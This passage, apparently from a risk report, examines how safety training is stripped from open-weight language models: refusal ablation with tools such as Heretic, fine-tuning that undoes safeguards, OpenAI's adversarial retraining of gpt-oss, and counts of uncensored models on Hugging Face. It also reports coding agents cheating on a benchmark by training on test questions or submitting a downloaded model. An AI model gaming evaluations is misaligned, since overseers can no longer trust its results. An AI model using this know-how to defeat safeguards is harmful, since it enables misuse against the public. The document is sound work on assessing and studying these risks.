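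His 2026 study suggests why the two can disagree in either direction. Heretic reads only the first 100 tokens of a response. Over that stretch, keywords and WildGuard agreed on average across 42 edited models, but they differed by a mean of 7 percentage points on individual models, in either direction. When Young applied the keywords to responses of up to 512 tokens, the refusal rate was about 8 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because long answers often contain a warning later on. The measures also agreed much less on edited models than on the originals.

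WildGuard's labels may also be wrong. No humans checked them in Young's study, and nobody has validated WildGuard against human judgement on models edited in this way. A second judge model's labels mostly matched WildGuard's, which is reassuring, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

Heretic also uses the keyword count to choose between edits. Because it favours edits that leave fewer of the listed phrases in the model's answers, it can settle on a model that avoids apologising but still doesn't help. The user sees a low count at the end and has no easy way to tell how often the model still fails to help.

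### A willing model may still answer badly

A response that isn't a refusal may be vague, wrong or harmless. Another classifier judged as harmful about 75% of the responses from the larger edited models that WildGuard didn't count as refusals. That judgement is about content and doesn't establish that the instructions would work. Similarly, in the Financial Times's tests, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 generated code for stealing credit card details, but The Irish Times doesn't report whether anybody ran it.

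Other researchers, cited by Young, have measured willingness and competence separately. David and Gervais removed a single direction from a model, which raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues found that their edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but that the models' size limited how well they succeeded. Both results are what one would expect, because the edits add no knowledge.

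The edit can also make a model worse, and the tool's scores may not show this. Young tried a modified single-direction edit on Gemma-4-31B that halved the refusals left by the standard version, from about 40% to 20%. The model's score on a programming test fell by 53 percentage points, yet the edit stayed within his limit on drift. His measure of drift, which Heretic also uses, covers only the first token of each response, so it can miss problems that appear later.

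Most of Young's edits did much less damage than this, and a programmer would soon notice that a model this badly damaged had stopped writing usable code. Damage is harder to notice in a subject the user doesn't know. If Colin asks his model about chemistry, he can see that it answers confidently, but he can't tell whether the original model would have given a better answer or whether either is correct.

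### Can anyone do it?

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's guardrails used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that now anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times only that this has become much easier for the average person.

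Ethayarajh's version is well supported. The software now automates the choices that once required experience, and users mostly just choose which model to edit and which candidate to keep. Schwartz's version is roughly right about skill but understates the hardware needed. DECCP could edit models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters with eight gigabytes of graphics memory, so a cheap laptop might be enough for the smallest models. The larger models in Young's 2026 study take up 44 to 66 gigabytes each before compression, and he edited them on a processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. A typical search there took 18 minutes with a single-direction method and 81 minutes with ARA. People can rent such processors by the hour for a modest cost, but setting up a rented machine takes some technical confidence.

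Young's two studies measure how the software performs when a researcher, rather than a novice, runs it, and the Financial Times's test is a single success. Nobody in these sources gave Heretic to a group of people like Colin and counted how many ended up with a compliant, intact model. Some would presumably give up during installation, and others would keep a damaged model without realising it.

For someone who only wants a model without refusals, those failures may not matter much. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 such models, so Colin can often download one instead of making his own. If a new release defeats the existing tools, he has to wait for someone to update them, but perhaps not for long. Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

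## How much skill does it take to teach a model something harmful?

Teaching a model something new is a different task from removing its refusals, although people often treat them as the same. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, writes that actors can fine-tune open models "with relative ease", whether to relax their guardrails or to specialise them for malicious tasks, but he gives no data of his own. Other researchers have shown many times that relaxing guardrails is easy. There is much less evidence about specialising models for malicious tasks, and most of it suggests that this is harder.

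### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a request with the answer the trainer wants, and software repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights so that those answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given an answer, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits skills with checkable results, but somebody has to build the tasks and the scoring.

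Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the software has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that cost. For a table of weights W, it stores the trained addition as the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The trainer can share this small "adapter" separately or add it into W. The computer still has to hold the whole model in memory during training, so LoRA makes it possible to train mid-sized models on a single graphics processor, but not the largest ones on a laptop.

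Refusal ablation makes the same kind of addition, with a rank of 1. But LoRA learns its addition from examples, so it can teach a model many different things if someone has the examples.

A short period of training can also teach a model only a limited amount. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the main phase of training, from trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples changes a model's behavior much more readily than its knowledge.

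### Ten examples can undo safety training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten specially designed examples, for less than $0.20, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and the attack also worked on the open-weight Llama 2. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA fine-tuning to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

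Researchers have since found attacks that take even less effort. Tse and colleagues cite work in which the safety-trained model supplied the harmful examples, so an attacker need not collect any, and other work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes the same weakness in guard models, which screen the requests that reach other AI systems. After fine-tuning on entirely harmless data, a guard model could no longer distinguish attacks from routine queries.

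None of these experiments taught a model a new subject. Ten examples can't contain much chemistry or programming. The twenty-cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what it costs to add an ability.

### Toolkits and hosted services

Fine-tuning a model used to require writing much of the training code, which open toolkits now provide. Axolotl users fill in a settings file that names the model, data and method. LLaMA-Factory offers similar choices through forms in a web browser. Unsloth focuses on reducing the memory and time that training takes, and its makers publish notebooks that users can run step by step.

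The user still has to supply the data and either choose settings or accept the defaults. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The toolkit will also train on bad data, and a run can finish without an error message and still produce a useless model. A beginner also has to deal with wrongly formatted files and processors that run out of memory. Tse and colleagues associate public fine-tuning tools with "skilled developers", which seems the right skill level for someone who has only the toolkit.

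Hosted services remove more of the work. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the company trains the model on its own machines. The company can see the data, so it can reject it or close the account. This screening doesn't always work, since the attack by Qi and colleagues went through such a service. An attacker who wants to avoid screening can download an open-weight model and rent a processor, but then has to manage the training.

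### Handing the job to a coding agent

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, can now do much of the work. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small model (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The agents had ten hours on one data-centre processor to improve the model's score on a given test. They had internet access but received no starter code, training data or recommended settings.

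In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Gemma model better at programming. It found data online, wrote the training code and started training, but the training would have taken longer than the time available. It cut the amount of data, fixed an evaluation failure caused by a missing file, and trained the model again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and the processor would have cost up to about $30 to rent. A person with no knowledge of fine-tuning could hardly have recovered from those failures without help.

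Across seven tests, the best agent raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions averaged 51.1%. Some of the gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the required format, because showing the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1%. The agents did best on narrow tasks with a clear score. One agent trained a Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On graduate-level science questions, almost all the agent-trained models remained below the 25% that guessing would give.

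Agents have improved since. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports 34.3% for GLM-5.2 and 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents can also choose the settings that toolkits leave to the user. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), they choose the learning rate, the LoRA rank and three other settings, but only within limits set by the researchers.

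Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied how agents worked in 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They describe the agents as reliable at carrying out a training plan, but this may overstate the agents' reliability, since the researchers could verify that training had started in only 900 of the runs. Once training had started, the agents were good at fixing faults and adjusting settings, but they almost never reconsidered the plan itself. They changed the training method, data source or sequence of stages between consecutive training attempts only 2.1% of the time. Their first choice of method also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started with full fine-tuning, and OpenAI's Codex with lighter, LoRA-type methods.

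Lim and colleagues then had a second agent advise the first. The first agent adopted all 22 suggestions for improving its current plan and none of the 21 for switching to a different one. When a human told the agent once, partway through, to switch, its final score was up to 17.44 percentage points higher than when it was left alone. Giving that instruction at the right time takes some knowledge of training, which Colin wouldn't have.

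Colin might also fail to notice that his agent had cheated. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for cheating, and caught agents training on the test questions or downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. Without such a judge, Colin would see a high score and assume that the training had worked.

None of these studies gave an agent to unskilled people and asked them to fine-tune a model. The researchers prepared the machine, wrote the instructions and supplied the test, and every task was harmless. A commercial agent might refuse to train a model for an openly harmful purpose. That may not stop an attacker, who could instead use GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that scored highest in the later comparison. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none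 of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. Helping to retrain another model is a different request, but this finding gives little reason to expect a refusal.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Researchers have studied harmful training far less than harmless training. The most detailed account of an attempt by experts is Wallace and colleagues' study of the larger gpt-oss model, carried out before its release. They imagined a well-funded attacker who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not have built it from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

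They first removed the refusals with a round of training that rewarded compliance. With only slight adjustments to the settings, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they trained the model to work through specialist problems while using a web browser. The training material came from public collections, OpenAI's internal collections and a set made for this training. They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

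| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three, as was the original gpt-oss |

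SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, security software and a browser. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, neither the model nor o3 solved anything without hints. The team also tried training on successful solutions and choosing the best of several possible next steps,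 but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too early.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

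Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Attackers with much smaller budgets can remove refusals, and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. The specialist data and expensive training therefore seem to have contributed less. In hacking, where the original model never refused the test tasks, the training achieved very little.

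On the working scale, the simulated attacker ranks near the top of the organised-group level. OpenAI's software makes it stronger than most such groups and closer to what Tse and colleagues call a well-resourced actor. A state programme might go further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

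### A stronger model and a different result

The finding about hacking may already be out of date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and delayed releasing the weights because the new model was so much better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, broadly as Wallace and colleagues did. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

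Practice helped much more this time partly because GLM-5.2 was a far stronger starting model than gpt-oss, and many of the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back were general ones. Z.ai may also have used more tasks or trained for longer. The two companies used different tests, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, experts can now use fine-tuning to add substantial hacking ability to a model.

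Z.ai, the model's developer, did that training, so the case doesn't show that such training has become easy. But some attackers can skip it, because once Z.ai released the weights, anyone with enough hardware could use the skill its engineers had trained into the model, and would at most have to remove some refusals.

### What the attacker still has to know

Software can now do much of the engineering for an attacker who does have to train a model. Toolkits provide the training code, and agents can choose workable settings and recover from many failures. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes an agent built for this work and stresses that training a model takes more than coding, because someone also has to plan the attempts, prepare suitable data and evaluate each result. The system includes written workflows, based on human experience, for some of these tasks. Planning is therefore partly automated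 too, but in the runs that Lim and colleagues studied, agents responded badly when a plan wasn't working.

Data and evaluation are harder to hand over to an AI agent when the subject is harmful. The agents in PostTrainBench could find good public data for mathematics or programming, and they could use a test to check whether each attempt had worked. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon can't download a test like that. Public biology tests measure related knowledge, and a higher score on one doesn't establish that the model's instructions would work in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues had PhD biologists write and check one of their tests, but most of their tests were still harmless stand-ins for the real task.

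Hacking is easier to teach in this respect because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. An agent can therefore practise and measure its progress without an expert reading every answer. If people with little skill become able to fine-tune models for harm, hacking will probably be the first area where they can.

Suppose Colin asks an agent to make his model better at laboratory work. It might collect some papers, train an adapter and report an improvement, but Colin couldn't tell whether the papers were relevant or whether the model had learned anything beyond their style. A trained microbiologist with the same agent could reject poor data and recognise a wrong answer. Zhang is right to grade technical skill and subject knowledge separately, because the agent can supply much of the technical skill the microbiologist lacks but little of the subject knowledge Colin lacks. The microbiologist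 would still have far fewer resources than Wallace and colleagues assumed, and none of these studies tested how far she could get with an agent.

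## How many safety-stripped models are there?

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to train or edit one, because others have already published thousands. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. Researchers and journalists have counted from about 6,000 to more than 12,000 on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Their totals differ mostly because they counted different things.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for safety-stripped models as part of a study of cybercrime. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked how people alter and republish open-weight models. 10a Labs made the largest of these counts while tracing how the models spread, and WXXI News gives a fourth figure without explaining its source. Two of the counts are of repositories, each of which is a page on the hub that holds a model's files.

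| Source | Data up to | Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | A program that infers a model's type from its description and its relatives | Models without safeguards, including copies | 11,598 of 17,104 examined |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keyword search | Repositories whose labels suggest weakened safeguards or role-play, including copies | 8,608 |
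| 10a Labs | Early March 2026, starting from January 2024 | Keyword search, then sorting by GPT-5 | Repositories linked to deliberate removal of safeguards, including copies and datasets | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Not stated | Abliterated models | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

### How the researchers counted

Sokhansanj used the simplest method. His program searched model names, tags and descriptions on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unlock" and "unsafe", and any word beginning with "abliterat". It then dropped image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't write text, but kept the doubtful cases.

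The search terms also included "roleplay", which brings in models trained to play characters in stories, often erotic ones. Some of these are safety-stripped, but people can train a model for roleplay without trying to remove its refusals. The 8,608 repositories therefore probably include some models that don't belong in a count of safety-stripped ones.

Lin and colleagues also began with a search, gathering 17,104 models, most of them by looking for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". They then mapped how the models were related, recording which model came from which and what data each was trained on. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as safety-trained, and used these to train a program that predicts a model's label from its own description and those of related models.

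This helps when a description is incomplete. The page for ToxicHermes, for example, doesn't state whether the model has safeguards. But its maker started from an uncensored model and trained it on a dataset of harmful answers, so the program could infer that ToxicHermes was uncensored too.

The program correctly classified about 99% of models whose labels were already known, compared with 74% for simple keyword matching. But the researchers had taken those labels from the models' descriptions and tags, so the result shows that the program is very good at reproducing what makers write about their models, which may differ from how the models behave. It also made some plain mistakes, such as classing Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored, apparently because the model's description includes a warning about its output.

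10a Labs searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had posted. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them into types and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360.

The 30.3% is the share of search results that GPT-5 discarded, not the error rate of the final count. Nobody knows how many of its decisions were wrong, because no human checked a sample. Still, the share is some evidence of how much a keyword search can overcount. If the same share of Sokhansanj's results were irrelevant, about 2,600 of his 8,608 repositories should not be counted. His search terms and filters were different, so the true number could be well above or below that.

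The WXXI News figure is the hardest to assess. The article gives no source for its totals, although it credits NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, with the finding that abliterated models outnumber those stripped by other methods. The word "abliterated" is also used loosely. Strictly, it covers only refusal ablation, but an online catalogue of more than 15,000 "abliterated" models also accepts fine-tuned and repackaged versions.

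### Why is an ordinary base model on the list?

Lin and colleagues report that Mistral-7B-v0.1, which they class as uncensored, has had nearly 20 million downloads, far more than most models in their study. The French company Mistral released it in September 2023 as a base model. It had no safeguards to strip, because Mistral had not yet trained it to act as an assistant or refuse dangerous requests.

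The model is on the list because Lin and colleagues count a model as "uncensored" if it lacks proper safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content, whether or not someone removed the safeguards. This is reasonable in a study of what criminals can use, since a criminal may not care why a model lacks safeguards. But it makes the study a poor guide to how many models people have tampered with.

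The definition affects the download figures most. Lin and colleagues give an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases from Mistral or from EleutherAI, a research group that published some early open-weight models. Those seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. Without them, the average falls to about 9,200, and it would fall further if other original releases appear lower on the list.

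The effect on the number of models is probably smaller. Most of the models Lin and colleagues examined came from searches for words like "uncensored", and only 1,566 came from searches for the names of well-known model families.

### From repositories to distinct models

10a Labs divides its 12,360 repositories into four types:

| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
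| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges, which blend uncensored models with others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

Excluding the datasets leaves 12,182 model repositories. Two-thirds of these (8,164) are compressed copies, about 2.4 for each of the 3,471 originals.

Suppose Marta, the engineer who removed a model's refusals one evening, uploads her version. One volunteer converts it for ordinary PCs, another for Apple computers, and a third for a program that runs models on graphics cards. There are now four repositories, but only Marta has removed any safeguards. All four matter when estimating how hard her model would be to suppress, since three copies would remain if she deleted hers. But only her original upload should count towards an estimate of how often people strip models.

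The copies are unevenly spread among the originals. Other people made about 1,800 copies of a single producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each, compared with about 1.9 each for the remaining originals. The overall average is also slightly off because the count starts in January 2024, so it includes copies compressed in 2024 from models stripped in 2023 but leaves out those originals.

Lin and colleagues' total shrinks similarly, from 11,598 models to 2,951, once the 8,647 they classify as compressed copies are removed. The corresponding figure for 10a Labs is 4,018 with merges and 3,471 without. Two teams with very different methods therefore arrive at roughly three to four thousand models that aren't just copies. Some of that agreement is luck, because Lin and colleagues include models from 2022 and 2023 and original releases like Mistral's, while 10a Labs covers eight more months,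 during which the Heretic tool came out.

Even 3,471 is too high a count of the different models to choose from. 10a Labs counted repositories and didn't check whether any of them held the same weights. Several producers also often strip the same popular release, as Young found when he compared rival versions of Olmo and Qwen models. These versions may differ in how often they refuse, but once several are available, another adds little for an end user.

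### How quickly the number is changing

These totals go out of date quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 original uncensored models published per month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after. If that pace continued, the number of originals passed 5,000 by August 2026.

Growth was uneven. Sokhansanj, whose data end two months before Heretic's release, saw it slowing and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. Growth the following winter was much faster than the trend in his data implied.

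Weidmann, Heretic's author, has published a running count of models released using the tool. In *Heretic 1.2 released*, posted under the name -p-e-w- about three months after the tool first came out, he reported more than 1,300, including quantized copies. He called this more than a third of all abliterated models ever published, which implies a total of fewer than 3,900 in early 2026. A few months later, WXXI News gave a figure of over 6,000. Growth could account for the difference, since 10a Labs recorded about 900 to 1,100 uploads a month early that year, though these included models stripped by other methods. Weidmann and WXXI may also have counted copies differently.

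Safety-stripped models are still a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj found were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site when he finished collecting data.

### What downloads can show

The number of published models doesn't show how many people use them, so researchers often turn to downloads. Weidmann, who developed Heretic, puts downloads of models made with it at 13 million, according to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners*. AutoKaam doesn't report any independent confirmation of this figure.

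Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across his whole collection, though he had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time.

Hugging Face records downloads for each repository but doesn't publish how many different users made them, so none of these figures can be read as a number of people. As Sokhansanj points out, someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine has to download it again. An automatic test that downloads a model every night would add 365 downloads a year without adding a user. Researchers who study these models also download them.

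Download counts can also understate the number of users, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj thinks this was rare for uncensored models in 2025, because he found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that gives programmers access to models hosted by others. Hugging Face's figures also omit copies that people get from other hubs. Nobody has measured how much download counts overstate or understate the number of users, so 13 million downloads could represent a few hundred thousand users or several million.

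Downloads are a better guide to which models are popular. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 of the 1,303 accounts that host these models received 86% of the downloads, so most published models seem to attract little interest. This is another reason not to measure the danger by the number of models, since a thousand uploads that hardly anyone downloads may matter less than one that becomes the default in a popular program.

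Sokhansanj's conclusion that people mostly want full-precision files is less reliable. He reports that quantized (compressed) versions make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. Yet he also reports that one account received 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. If most of that account's downloads were of compressed copies, the 10.1% and 21.5% figures can hardly both be right. Sokhansanj worked out each model's precision from its labels and treated unlabeled models as full precision, so he probably missed many compressed ones. This matters for judging who the users are, because compressed copies are the ones that run on ordinary computers.

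### Do the models do what their labels promise?

A maker who calls a model "uncensored" may be wrong. Sokhansanj checked by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and to five that still had their original safety training. The requests, which another model drafted and he edited by hand, included a script for a phishing attack on elderly people, instructions for making methamphetamine at home and a denial of the Holocaust. GPT-5 labelled whether each answer complied, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

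On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier draft of the study.) For directly harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the changes had not obviously broken the models, but the test didn't measure whether their answers were correct.

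The average for the unmodified models depends heavily on one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which complied with 39% of the requests. The other four each complied with 18% or less. Many people would also consider some of the requests harmless. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Sokhansanj included because he was also testing compliance with Chinese rules.

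The 80% figure doesn't necessarily apply to the rest of the 8,608 models. Sokhansanj's procedure for choosing the 20 he tested favoured large, recent models that looked modified. The smallest has about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in his collection is about 8 billion. Eighteen of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the test shows that those labels are usually meaningful but provides little evidence about the role-play models.

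Lin and colleagues got a broadly similar result with different models and requests. Their 84 uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models. Compressed copies answered 68% of the requests and the models they came from answered 72%, so a copy is about as useful as the original to someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse.

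In both tests, the average "uncensored" model still failed to comply with between a fifth and a third of the requests. A count of models with that label therefore includes some that are only partly uncensored. Young's attempts with Heretic also left some models refusing often.

### Models that nobody counts

These counts all concentrate on Hugging Face, but models also circulate elsewhere. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the models they had found and located 3,826 of them, about a third, on at least one. The Chinese hubs OpenCSG and ModelScope had 2,473 and 1,670 of them, respectively. Sokhansanj plays down ModelScope because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there, but that evidently hasn't kept them off the site. Lin and colleagues searched only for models they already knew from Hugging Face, so they would have missed any published only on another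 hub.

After 10a Labs finished collecting data, a redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies. The total of 12,360 still includes those copies, so it is higher than the number that remain available.

Models with uninformative names are harder to find. All three studies rely mainly on what makers write about their models, and a maker who wants to avoid attention can leave out the word "uncensored". A search for such words would also miss models whose makers accidentally weakened the safety training while fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose.

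The largest gap is probably private tampering. If Colin runs Heretic on his own computer and keeps the result, or shares it only with a friend or a private chat group, no researcher can count it. Most tool users may well keep their models private, since uploading one takes extra effort and brings them nothing. Criminal groups and state programmes probably do the same, because they have good reasons not to advertise. A census of Hugging Face counts only people who choose to publish, and they may be quite unlike those who tamper in private.

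## Who makes safety-stripped models, who spreads them and who uses them?

10a Labs found at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts that had removed a model's safeguards and posted the result between January 2024 and early March 2026. Most of these accounts (61%) had posted only one such model. Twenty-two accounts made 31% of the 3,471 original safety-stripped models, or about 49 each.

These prolific producers work in different ways. One used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. Another has been fine-tuning models on data without refusals since January 2024, almost two years before Heretic came out, and is probably a skilled individual on the working scale. The Heretic user is harder to place because the published models would look the same whether a patient person ran the program by hand every day or an engineer automated the job.

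In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj judged from account names that most accounts hosting safety-stripped models belong to individuals or small teams. Names are weak evidence, since a company or government could easily use an invented one, but the work doesn't require an institution.

### A few accounts make most of the copies

There are nearly as many redistributors as producers. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, but three of them made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest made 2,905, or 36%. Its operators, who describe themselves as a team, have automated part of the work and take requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussion threads so far. User requests therefore partly determine which models they compress. The person behind another of the three accounts claims to belong to the same team, and the two accounts together made 40% of the copies.

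Only some redistributors look for models without safeguards. One of the three leading accounts chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Another converts models of all kinds. Of the more than 26,000 it has converted, only 364 (about 1.4%) are on 10a Labs' list, although 10a Labs gives the share as 6%. A third kind of redistributor is a community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers.

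10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. Redistributors take what producers have posted publicly. They don't need to know how to remove a safeguard, or care whether a model has one, because they run the same conversion on every model. A tamper-resistant safeguard would affect them only by leaving fewer stripped models to convert.

### Did Heretic cause the growth?

10a Labs credits Heretic with much of the recent growth in supply. The 10a Labs data contain no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November. The table compares the months before and after the tool appeared. The monthly totals are from 10a Labs, and the other figures are calculated from its counts, assuming that Heretic's 54% share of output in early 2026 held for the whole period.

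| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals per month | 89 | 338 |
| Made with Heretic | 0 | About 183 |
| Made another way, or not labelled | 89 | About 155 |
| New producers per month | About 29 | About 92 |

The November figures support 10a Labs, because Heretic's output seems to have added to other production rather than replaced it. The 132 Heretic models were 55.5% of that month's originals, which leaves about 106 whose producers either didn't use Heretic or didn't mention it. That is slightly above the old average of 89. If existing producers had merely switched from an older tool to Heretic, the number should have fallen.

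The claim is weaker for the following months, because the number of models not labelled as made with Heretic rose too, accounting for roughly a quarter of the total increase. Some of these may be Heretic models that nobody labelled. 10a Labs couldn't tell how producers had made 21% of all originals, and for another 17% it knew they had used abliteration but not which tool.

10a Labs also writes that Heretic expanded the number of producers from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, but this is a running total that would have grown anyway. At the earlier rate, about 130 new producers would have appeared in those four and a half months, and about 415 did. Heretic can explain only part of the difference. By 10a Labs' count, Heretic users made an average of 4.6 models each, so the roughly 820 Heretic models probably came from about 180 accounts. Even if all of those accounts were new, they would be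 less than half of the newcomers. The others either used Heretic without saying so or started for a different reason.

New base models are one possible reason. Sokhansanj noticed that earlier jumps in the number of uncensored models followed major open-weight releases, such as Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's models later that year. If several popular models came out the following winter, producers would have had more models to modify, whatever tools they had. Coding agents also improved during this period and may have helped beginners use the older scripts.

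Publicity is a less likely cause of the first jump. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, charted how many GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) Heretic. The count stayed low until February 2026, then climbed steeply to more than 15,000 by April. Supply had already jumped in November, when few people had heard of the tool. 10a Labs stopped collecting data in early March, so its figures would miss most of the effect of the later attention.

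Heretic may also have made producers more persistent. Only 48.7% of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning, even though many Heretic users had had only a few weeks to make a second. But Heretic may instead have attracted people who already planned to make many models, since they had good reason to choose the quickest tool.

10a Labs writes that before Heretic, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals. This is probably an exaggeration, since hobbyists already had scripts for it.

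Researchers could separate these causes with mostly public data. They could check whether each account that adopted Heretic had published stripped models before, which would distinguish newcomers from people who switched tools. They could count stripped versions per new base model, to avoid mistaking an increase in base model releases for an effect of Heretic. Heretic also did not support every model from the start, so they could compare the number of stripped versions of a model before and after Heretic began to support it. If the number rose soon after, and similar models showed no such rise, it would be hard to attribute the rise to anything else.

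For now, it seems likely that Heretic caused a large part of the increase in models and a smaller part of the increase in people.

### What the makers say they want

Eric Hartford's essay *Uncensored Models* gives one of the fullest explanations of why somebody would make a safety-stripped model. Hartford makes the Dolphin models, which are among the most widely used uncensored ones. He wrote the essay when people still removed refusals by fine-tuning, and it includes instructions for repeating his work on a model called WizardLM. He filtered WizardLM's training data to remove refusals and answers he considered biased, then trained a base model on the rest, which took about 26 hours on four rented data-centre processors.

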